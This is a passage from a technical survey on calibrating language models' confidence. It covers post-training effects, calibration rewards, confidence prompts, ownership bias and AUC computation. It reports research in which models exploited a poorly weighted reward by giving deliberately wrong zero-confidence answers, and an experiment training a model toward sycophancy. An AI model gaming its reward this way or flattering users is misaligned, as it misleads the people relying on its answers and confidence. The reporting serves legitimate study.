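The base model was also poorly calibrated when it had to state its confidence. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.53, higher than after training, because it was overconfident and only 39.7% accurate. The other six datasets are better evidence that training harmed calibration, because accuracy barely changed after training while the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

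### Models before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early public measurement of how post-training affects calibration. On part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, the ECE of the probabilities for the answer letters rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it does not show which stage made calibration worse.

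Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of the open model Mistral-7B with a version trained with SFT and a version trained with SFT followed by DPO. They measured confidence by sampling, as in their other experiments. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration only after training with a proper loss such as cross-entropy, but the comparison covers only one model family and one DPO recipe. The damage from DPO can be reduced afterwards. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), temperature scaling and two kinds of further fine-tuning all improved the calibration of DPO versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo2-7B.

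In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models on three multiple-choice tests. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, then asked the model in a second prompt how likely that answer was to be correct. Four of the nine comparisons appear here, in per cent, with the base model first. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

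| | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | ECE of answer probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |

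In all nine comparisons, stated confidence rose, the answer probabilities became more concentrated on one option, and their ECE got worse. For Mistral and Qwen on MMLU, ECE got much worse while accuracy barely changed, which is hard to explain except by this concentration.

The ECE of stated confidence, by contrast, improved in six of the nine comparisons, because most of the base models had stated too little confidence. On ARC-Easy, Llama's stated confidence rose by 41 points while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%, so its calibration got much better. On MMLU, a similar rise resulted in overconfidence. Qwen was still underconfident on ARC-Easy after tuning, at 60.4% confidence and 81.6% accuracy. So instruction tuning reliably raises stated confidence, but whether the tuned model is overconfident depends on how confident the base model was. The base model's confidence also varies with the prompts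 and questions. Damani and colleagues used different ones and found the same Qwen base model to be overconfident.

### Evidence that does not fit

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-training helped. The post-trained Qwen3 models had a lower ECE and a higher AUC than their base versions, across model sizes and with all three methods of measuring confidence. Higher accuracy could explain some of the fall in ECE, as it does in Ma and colleagues' study, but it does not so easily explain the higher AUC. The result conflicts with Proskurina and colleagues' results for answer probabilities but fits better with their results for stated confidence.

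Xie and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of training methods. They trained Qwen3-4B further on the same data with SFT, GRPO or DPO, and tested it on seven tasks. The average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 with SFT, 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO. The AUC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 with SFT, hardly changed with GRPO (0.809) and fell to 0.785 with DPO. Contrary to what the paper's abstract suggests, the two reward-based methods, GRPO and DPO, did not make calibration worse. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so that earlier training may have done most of the damage to its calibration.

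The good result for SFT shows that supervised training can repair a confidence score, but not that ordinary instruction tuning on example conversations leaves calibration intact. The training data included examples in which the model judged whether its own answers were correct, and that same judgement was the confidence score on three of the seven tasks. On those tasks, SFT trained the score directly, with a proper loss. After SFT, about 82% of the trivia questions had a score between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 6% before. The Mistral comparison is better evidence about the effect of ordinary instruction tuning.

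In one experiment, even a reward for flattery did not clearly worsen calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for words that express certainty. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE of the answer probabilities rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment does not show the collapse named in the title. The training may have been too weak. It lasted 750 steps with a KL penalty, and in two of three prompts that Sahoo checked beforehand, the model corrected the planted error. The test may also have missed an effect because the exam questions contained no planted answers.

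### Rewarding honest confidence

If overconfidence comes from rewards that ignore calibration, a reward that includes it should remove the problem. Damani and colleagues tested this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, whose expected value for an answer with a chance p of being right is, as before, (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

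p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the true chance that the answer is right. That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1.0 gives 0.40. Under the right-or-wrong reward, both would average 0.7.

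On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for right-or-wrong training. Its AUC was 0.69 instead of 0.50, and its accuracy was 62.1%, less than a percentage point lower. In a second experiment, on mathematics, its ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26 at about the same accuracy. The prompt also told RLCR models to reason about their uncertainty before giving a number, but this explains little of the gain. On HotpotQA, adding the instruction to the model with right-or-wrong training lowered its ECE only to 0.34, and removing it from the RLCR model raised the ECE only to 0.09.

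The improvement was weaker on unfamiliar tasks. Across the six other datasets, the HotpotQA-trained model's ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the ordinary model but still high. When the researchers sampled several different answers to one question, the confidences often added up to more than 1, even though only one of the answers could be right.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some rewards similar to RLCR's favor deliberately wrong answers when the penalty is too large relative to the reward for being right. With the Brier penalty alone and no reward for being right, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect score. Doubling the penalty in RLCR makes the expected reward for an honest answer p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is right. This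 is negative whenever p is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0, scores better.

Models learned to exploit this. With the Brier penalty alone, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell to nearly zero on all four datasets. With the doubled penalty, its accuracy on a HotpotQA variant was 53.0% on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% after training for correctness alone. The doubled penalty also reduced accuracy to nearly zero on one mathematics dataset but barely changed it on another. With RLCR's own weighting, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

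Tan and colleagues also trained models with a series of rewards that penalized overconfidence increasingly heavily. The models' average overconfidence mostly fell as the penalty rose, and training for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. The main exception was a run in which many badly formatted replies lowered the measured accuracy. This supports the explanation more strongly than any single before-and-after comparison, because the researchers changed the reward in steps and overconfidence changed with it.

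### Training reasoning and confidence separately

RLCR uses one combined reward for the whole reply, so the confidence penalty also affects how the model reasons. Ma and colleagues argue that this reduces accuracy. When an overconfident model's more confident responses are more often right, a training step that lowers confidence also tends to make those better responses less likely. They prove that in this case improving accuracy and improving calibration require opposing changes to the model's weights. Giving the best answer with calibrated confidence still maximises RLCR's reward, but the two goals can conflict during training, before the model reaches that optimum.

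Decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO) has the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence last. The reward for correctness changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward changes only those of the confidence tokens. The confidence reward is minus the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of this attempt's correctness and the share of eight attempts at the same question that were right.

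Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, and RLCR reached 56.5% with an ECE of 0.139. Ordinary GRPO scored 60.4%, but only 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, as RLCR does. RLCR scored less than a point below that second version. On AIME24 the loss was larger, from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that set has only 30 problems. The better evidence for separate training is that removing the separation from DCPO lowered its accuracy to 57.3% and doubled its ECE to 0.258.

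DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, a weakness that Tan and colleagues also point out. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for a right attempt and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones minimizes its average distance from the target by always stating 0.85, because most of its attempts are right. The reward therefore favours some overconfidence on questions the model usually gets right, and the theory does not guarantee the low ECE measured in experiments.

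The separation did help with ranking and resolution. On AIME24, the AUC of stated confidence was 0.556 for GRPO, 0.823 for RLCR and 0.914 for DCPO. RLCR's confidences clustered at the extremes of the scale, whereas DCPO's were spread more evenly, which gives an evaluator more thresholds to choose from.

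## Asking a model to state its confidence

Damani et al. and Ma et al. trained models to state their confidence better, but most evaluators have to use a model as its developer released it. They can ask for an answer and a confidence score in the same prompt, which requires only one reply and works through any interface that returns text.

### A prompt and its parser

This prompt is a reworded version of the one in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, which tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question:

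```
Work through the question in a few short steps, then pick one option.
Reply in exactly this format:

Explanation: [your steps]
Answer: [one letter from A to J]
Confidence (0-100): [the chance that your answer is correct, in per cent]

Question: [question and options]
```

The evaluator's program then has to find the two values in the reply. It usually does this with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. This one finds the confidence:

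`Confidence \(0-100\):\s*(\d+)`

The parsing pattern matches the label, skips any spaces and captures the digits that follow. If a reply ends in "Confidence (0-100): 85%", the pattern captures 85, which the program divides by 100. A similar pattern captures the letter after "Answer:". If the model writes 0.85 instead of 85, the confidence pattern captures only the first 0, and the program records a confidence of zero for a confident answer. Comparing some of the raw replies with the parsed values will catch this kind of error.

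Many replies contain no usable value. The researchers wrote a long list of patterns to allow for variations in format, and still had to drop 17% of the replies on average. Some models gave the right answer without naming an option, and some reasoning models ran out of tokens before naming one. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the weakest models, gave as many as 5,000 invalid replies to about 12,000 questions.

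*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) and *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) cover most of the variations on this method. The evaluator can ask for several guesses, each with its own probability, and keep the most probable one. The evaluator can also ask for reasoning first, or get the answer and then ask in a second request how likely it is to be correct. Xiong and colleagues also asked for a confidence in each step of the reasoning and multiplied the results, so five steps at 0.95 give a confidence of 0.77.

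A model can state its confidence in words instead of numbers. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted each phrase to a probability using either a survey of 123 people or the accuracy of the answers given with that phrase on a separate set of questions. In another method, the model hedges in its own words and a second model scores how confident the reply sounds.

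### Why the number is not a stored probability

A model writes a confidence score such as "85" the same way it writes any other text. The network might give "95" a probability of 0.4, "90" 0.3 and "85" 0.1, and the software picks one of them. Each is the probability of writing that number, not the probability that the answer is correct. The network has no component that looks up the probability it gave to the answer and copies it into the reply.

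Pretraining does not create such a link either. The next-token loss rewards a model for predicting which number a writer would write, whether or not the writer was right. Suppose people write "I'm 95% sure" about claims that turn out to be true 70% of the time. A base model that predicted this text perfectly would also write 95%, so it would be overconfident about the claims even though it was well calibrated about what people write. Later training rarely corrects this, since the usual rewards either ignore the stated number or favour a high one.

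Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They suggest that the models imitate how people express confidence. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training text.

The confidences a model states do not always add up as probabilities must. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models by asking how confident they were in each of the four options of MMLU questions, one option at a time. Only one option is correct, so the four confidences should sum to 100%. When the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer, the average sum was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked for the confidence.

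### The two studies from 2023

Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. They compared stated confidence with what they call the model's conditional probability. Most of the models did not reveal token probabilities, so they estimated it by drawing ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. Their baseline is therefore a form of sampling consistency. The ECE for the two OpenAI models was:

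| | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, share of ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, one guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, share of ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, one guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, four guesses with probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

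The paper's best-known result is that stated confidence often halves the ECE. A single guess was enough to halve it on TriviaQA. On the other two sets, a single guess lowered the ECE by only 8% to 21%, and most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses. Tian and colleagues based this approach on the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before they answer. It may also help simply because a model that has to divide its confidence among four guesses has less left for the first one.

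The other models benefited less. With one guess, Claude 1 had a higher ECE than its baseline on SciQ (0.265 against 0.216), and the results for Llama-2-70B were mixed. Extra guesses also did little to improve ranking. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers kept. They label this AUC, but it is not the area under an ROC curve. For ChatGPT, going from one guess to four raised it from 0.744 to 0.763 on SciQ and lowered it from 0.545 to 0.455 on TruthfulQA.

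Xiong and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion after testing five models on eight datasets that included arithmetic, law and ethics. With a simple prompt, GPT-3.5 had an average ECE of 0.377 and an average AUC of 0.551 for separating right from wrong answers, while GPT-4 had 0.180 and 0.627. Other prompts lowered the ECE, but none was consistently best, and the AUC stayed low. In one test, GPT-4 reasoned through the GSM8K arithmetic problems, got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its confidence scores could not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

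The two papers are compatible. Tian and colleagues showed that stated confidence was better calibrated than one alternative, and Xiong and colleagues showed that it was poorly calibrated in absolute terms. Both findings hold for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where asking for four guesses cut the ECE by more than half but still left it at 0.198.

### Stated and internal confidence on single cases

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that 30 open models stated with their internal probabilities. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and were tested on ten tasks. For the eight classification tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, and the internal measure was the softmax probability of the chosen option.

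Across single cases, the average correlation between the two scores was 0.135, so either score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. When the scores are first averaged for each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation rises to 0.483, but much of it arises because instruction-tuned models have higher values of both scores than base models. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was −0.005. An evaluator deciding which cases to send to a human needs the single-case figure.

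Stated confidence and option probability correlate weakly partly because both hardly vary. Many instruction-tuned models gave nearly every answer a stated confidence close to the maximum and an option probability close to 1. Models whose stated scores were more spread out tended to have higher correlations. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, for example, the standard deviation of the stated scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 for the 14-billion-parameter base models, and the average correlation across the matched models fell from 0.340 to 0.218. But a wider spread also went with a larger average gap between stated scores and option probabilities, so it does not make the stated scores accurate.

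Option probabilities can be miscalibrated too, so a low correlation does not show which of the two scores is wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked stated confidence against the correct answers, and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models.

This gap may overstate the effect of tuning, because the two groups had different prompts. The base models' prompts included two worked examples with middling confidence scores, either 5 and 6 or 4 and 5, while the tuned models' prompts included at most one example score, a 2. The researchers' tests show that example scores influence a model's scores, so the examples may have kept the base models' scores near the middle of the scale. Proskurina and colleagues, who used different prompts, found that tuning lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six of nine comparisons. The weak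 correlation on single cases is better supported than the gap, at least for open models of this size. Most had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none was a frontier model.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

A chat model receives a series of messages, each marked as coming from the user or from the model (the "assistant"). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on whose message contains it. For each MMLU question, they put the four answer options, one at a time, in either the assistant's message or the user's. Then they asked the model for its confidence, as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", or measured the probability it assigned to "true".

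Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. Across the six open models, the average increase was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. ECE increased by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261, respectively. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, stated percentages were 11 points higher and ECE was 0.087 higher. The open models showed the same pattern on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without options.

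The researchers call this an ownership bias and suggest that the model in effect treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Flattery of the user would have the opposite effect, making the model more confident in the user's answer. The wording of the prompts may have contributed, since one version of the percentage prompt used "your answer" and the other used "the answer".

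One recommendation is to present the model's answer as user input before asking for its confidence. An evaluator can do this by opening a new conversation, putting the question and the proposed answer in the user's message, and asking how likely the answer is to be correct. This requires a second call to the model but no retraining.

The bias may also explain why the two older studies disagree about whether a second call helps. Tian and colleagues asked for the confidence in the same conversation, after the model's own reply, and ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ rose from 0.234 to 0.340. Xiong and colleagues asked in a separate conversation that presented the reply as a "possible answer", and of the prompts they tested, this one improved GPT-4's results most consistently.

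The reduction in ECE probably makes the remedy look better than it is. On MMLU, the measurement covered all four options of every question, three of which are always wrong. Anything that makes an overconfident model less confident will lower the ECE on such a set, even if it lowers confidence in right and wrong options equally. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUC, and in their plots the confidences for right and wrong answers mostly overlap. Changing the message therefore reduces inflated confidence, but there is little evidence that it helps rank right answers above wrong ones.

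### Hedging words

The study of 80 models compared stated numbers with hedging. Its prompt also told models to hedge in words if they were unsure. The researchers removed the stated number from each reply, and another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rated how certain the rest sounded on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, these ratings had an ECE and an AUC about 10% better than those of the next-best method, and they outperformed both stated numbers and token probabilities.

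The average hides a large difference between weak and strong models. These five are from the full results:

| | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, words | AUC, number | AUC, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 26.3% | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.495 | 0.760 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 0.361 | 0.334 | 0.599 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
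| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 84.6% | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

For the weak models, hedging words separated right from wrong answers much better than numbers did. For GPT-4.1 there was no difference in AUC, and for Grok 3 and the DeepSeek model the numbers were better on both measures.

The researchers say small models got good results partly because they often ignored the instructions or wrote replies with no sign of how certain they were. The judging model rated such replies as uncertain, and most of them were also wrong. The AUC therefore partly reflects the judge's ability to spot a bad reply, which is useful for filtering but is not evidence that the small models could assess their own uncertainty. The judge was also given the question. Its instructions were to consider only how certain the reply sounded, but its own knowledge of the answer could still have affected the rating.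 The researchers did only a small test of the judge, on short sentences with phrases such as "highly likely" and "doubtful", and its ratings followed the strength of the phrase.

Tian and colleagues found that numbers worked at least as well as phrases chosen from a fixed list. The results for phrases depend heavily on how they are converted to probabilities. For ChatGPT on TruthfulQA, the ECE was 0.306 with the probabilities from the survey and 0.125 with probabilities fitted to the model's own accuracy. An evaluator with some labelled cases can correct numbers in the same way, so this improvement is not specific to words. For a strong model, there is little reason to pay for a second model to interpret the hedges.

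The table also suggests that stated confidence scores have become more useful. Grok 3's AUC of 0.790 is well above the 0.627 that Xiong and colleagues measured for GPT-4, though the questions were different.

### Reasoning before the number

In the 2023 studies, reasoning did not improve the models' stated confidence much. Tian and colleagues asked for a short explanation before the guess and found no noticeable gain in calibration from this or other chain-of-thought prompts. Xiong and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy while confidence stayed between 80% and 100%. The ECE fell because more answers were right, although the models were no better at judging them.

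Longer reasoning, by contrast, made one model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, on 270 questions. Their program added the word "Wait" to make the model continue if it stopped too early, and cut the reasoning off at a set limit. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning instead of none, the AUC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and its accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Its average confidence in right answers stayed at about 95%, while its confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, so it was still badly overconfident when it was wrong.

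The results for factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly changed the answers there. With about 200 tokens of reasoning, accuracy rose from 51% to 53%, but the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. The improvement in AUC must have come from the confidence scores rather than from easier cases. The reasoning used about as many tokens as ten short answers to the same question.

Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no stored confidence to report, so it must first write out alternative answers, and the number then summarises how much those answers disagree. Asked where Charles Babbage was born, for example, the model might write Cambridge, then London, then Cambridge again, and state 80%. To test this, they gave the reasoning to a separate model, which could predict a very similar confidence from the text alone. The reasoning therefore contains enough information to produce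 the number, but the network may also have had that information beforehand, as the training experiments described below suggest.

The 80-model study supports the same conclusion on a larger scale. The Qwen3 models were better calibrated in reasoning mode than in ordinary mode, and reasoning models made fewer highly confident errors. For models trained to reason, the best-supported change to the prompt is therefore to let them reason before they state a number. The evidence is weaker for older chat models that add a sentence or two of explanation.

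### The wording of the prompt

Zhang and colleagues measured how much irrelevant wording affects stated confidence. They put short remarks before the questions and tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some remarks criticised the model's last answer, some praised it, and some were nonsense, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The average stated confidence, on the scale from 0 to 10, and its correlation with the option probabilities were:

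| | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No remark | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.146 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Nonsense | 8.65 | 0.178 |
| Instruction to report the softmax probabilities | 8.40 | 0.223 |

All three kinds of remark, even criticism, raised average confidence slightly and lowered the correlation by between a third and a half. The last row directly tests whether a model can report its own probabilities when told to. The instruction did not significantly change the average confidence or the correlation.

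Example scores in the prompt had a larger influence. When both worked examples had the same confidence score, the models' own scores bunched together. When one example had a very high score, the models mostly answered with 8 to 10. The correlation was highest when the two example scores were close but not equal. This is useful for choosing a prompt, but part of any measured confidence therefore comes from the examples.

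An evaluator should therefore use one fixed prompt for every case and publish it with the results. A calibration figure applies only to a particular model and prompt, and can change if someone adds a friendly greeting to the system message. It also makes sense to test the prompt on some labelled cases first. Zhang and colleagues advise against using stated confidence for fine distinctions if nearly all the scores are 9 or 10. Asking for confidence does not seem to affect the models' accuracy, which stayed the same when the request was left out.

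### Training on a proper score

Prompts cannot supply what training left out, which is a penalty for stating the wrong number. The calibration rewards that Damani and colleagues used add one through reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) does it by fine-tuning, with a version of the Brier score that applies to the probabilities of the confidence tokens. If the model can state the levels c₁, c₂ and so on, and gives level cₖ a probability of wₖ, one can write a loss of this kind as

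Σₖ wₖ · (cₖ − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. As with the ordinary Brier score, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the level closest to the answer's true chance of being correct. The paper proves that its score is proper. The training used a fixed set of confidence tokens, and the ability carried over to other ways of expressing confidence. Whether it extends to long conversations is an open question, and the researchers point out that calibration in practice also depends on the data and on how well the training works.

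Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They added a small set of trainable weights and a probe, a simple function that turns the network's final activations into a number between 0 and 1, and used this number as the score instead of asking the model to state one. They trained both the weights and the probe, with a squared-error loss, to predict the probability that the original model would give to the correct option. The prediction came before any answer or reasoning.

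Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with this probability on topics held out from training. Afterwards, the probe's correlation was 0.73. Part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of text, but the result shows that the trained network can compute a good estimate of its own accuracy in a single pass, without first writing out alternatives. It does not prove that the original model already held a finished estimate, because the training also changed the network.

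To find out what the probe had learned to track, the researchers then compared its output with accuracy and with consistency, which is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly across the options. The two measures differ most when a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. If it gives a wrong option 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88.

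On arithmetic, where the held-out questions were close to the training questions, the probe's confidence tracked accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from specialties outside the training set, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. For most of the other models, the probe's confidence on the science and medical questions also correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. The probe gave high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably chose the same wrong option.

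Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy when a model knows a subject fairly well, because the answers it gives consistently are then usually right. This probably explains why Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and could do so on new datasets, but learned to track accuracy later and only on questions similar to the training ones. Evaluators therefore need to recheck a model on each new subject, even if it was trained to be calibrated on another set of questions. Its confidence score is most likely to miss errors that the model makes every time.

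## What AUC needs and what tied or missing scores do to it

Overconfidence alone does not change a model's AUC, because AUC depends only on how the scores order the cases. Having very few distinct scores can change it a lot. If half the answers in a test set have a confidence of 95%, the scores do not order those answers, so the AUC depends partly on how the evaluator treats ties.

### Counting pairs and drawing the curve

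AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive case has the higher score, with half credit for ties. Suppose a model gives these class probabilities to nine cases:

| Class probability | Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 3 |

There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The positive case has the higher score in 15 of them, the same score in 3 and the lower score in 2, so the AUC is (15 + 1.5) / 20 = 0.825.

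The ROC curve gives the same number. At a threshold above every score, no case counts as positive and the curve is at (0, 0). Lowering the threshold to 0.95 correctly flags 2 of the 4 positives and falsely flags 1 of the 5 negatives, so the next point has a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a true-positive rate of 0.5. A threshold of 0.80 gives (0.2, 0.75), 0.20 gives (0.4, 1) and 0.05 gives (1, 1). If straight lines join the points, the area under them is 0.05 + 0.175 + 0.6 = 0.825.

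Ties appear on the curve as sloping lines. At 0.95, two positives and one negative cross the threshold together, so the curve moves up by 0.5 and right by 0.2. The rectangle with those sides has an area of 0.10, which represents the 2 of 20 pairs that are tied at 0.95. The sloping line cuts the rectangle in half, so each tied pair gets half credit. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, quotes the usual justification that, with no other information about the tied cases, the curve should show the average of the best and worst orders they could be in.

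AUC also works for scores that are not probabilities. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how well two scores separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. One is the average log-probability of a sentence's tokens, a negative number with no obvious threshold. The other comes from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For Llama-3.1-8B on Swedish sentences, the AUC was 0.65 for the log-probability and 0.74 for the classifier.

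The scores do have to be comparable from one case to another. On a Dutch test of paired, nearly identical sentences, the same model gave the grammatical sentence a higher log-probability in 84% of the pairs. When Wang and colleagues compared every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, the AUC was only 0.62. A sentence's probability also depends on its meaning and choice of words, which differ much more between pairs than within them.

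### A model that answers only yes or no

Suppose a language model labels 100 positive and 100 negative cases and returns nothing but "yes" or "no". It says "yes" to 80 of the positives, a sensitivity of 0.80, and "no" to 90 of the negatives, a specificity of 0.90. An evaluator can code the answers as 1 and 0 and ask a program for the AUC. The 10,000 pairs divide as follows:

| Positive case | Negative case | Pairs | Credit |
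|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 80 × 90 = 7,200 | 7,200 |
| yes | yes | 80 × 10 = 800 | 400 |
| no | no | 20 × 90 = 1,800 | 900 |
| no | yes | 20 × 10 = 200 | 0 |

The AUC is 8,500 / 10,000 = 0.85. With se for sensitivity and sp for specificity, the same count is

se · sp + ½ [se(1 − sp) + (1 − se)sp] = (se + sp) / 2,

as Muschelli proves. This is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. The calculation is correct, but calling the result an AUC suggests that the evaluator measured a ranking, when the model only sorted the cases into two groups.

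Now suppose the model had a finer score behind its answers and said "yes" whenever that score passed a threshold. The 7,200 pairs in the first row would still be in the right order, and the 200 in the last row would still be in the wrong order. The finer score could settle the 2,600 tied pairs either way. If it got all of them wrong, the AUC would be 0.72, and if it got all of them right, 0.98. In general,

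se · sp ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − se)(1 − sp).

*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives the same bounds from the shape of the curve. The curve must pass through the point (0.10, 0.80) and can never fall. The lowest such curve runs along the bottom to 0.10, jumps to 0.80 and stays there until the right-hand edge, giving an area of 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. The highest jumps to 0.80 at the left-hand edge and to 1 at 0.10, giving an area of 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98. The yes/no figure of 0.85 is exactly halfway between them.

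Both extremes require a strange score. The lowest curve, for example, describes a model that gives its highest scores only to negative cases. *The Area under an ROC Curve with Limited Information* (van den Hout, 2003) shows that the bounds are tighter if the curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right. A score has a concave curve if a higher value always means a better chance that the case is positive. In the example, a concave curve can't dip below the two straight lines that join (0, 0), (0.10, 0.80) and (1, 1), so the lowest possible AUC rises to 0.85. A concave curve also has to stay on or below some straight line through its known point. The most favourable line cuts a triangle with an area of 0.04 off the top-left corner of the plot, so the highest possible AUC falls to 0.96.

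This makes it unfair to compare the 0.85 with the full AUC of an ordinary classifier. For example, a classifier's scores might follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each class. If one of its thresholds gives the same sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90, the curves' centres are 2.12 standard deviations apart, and Sameni's formula for this case gives an AUC of 0.93. A results table would show 0.93 for the classifier and 0.85 for the language model, although at that threshold the two make the same number of errors of each kind. The 0.08 difference comes entirely from the classifier's other thresholds, which the language model does not have.

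The straight lines also include points that the user can't reach with the model's answers alone. For example, the user can reach (0.55, 0.90) on the upper line only by changing a random half of the model's "no" answers to "yes". Muschelli recommends comparing the yes/no predictor with the other classifier at that classifier's best threshold, using sensitivity and specificity or overall accuracy. A later section covers fixed-threshold measures, including F1.

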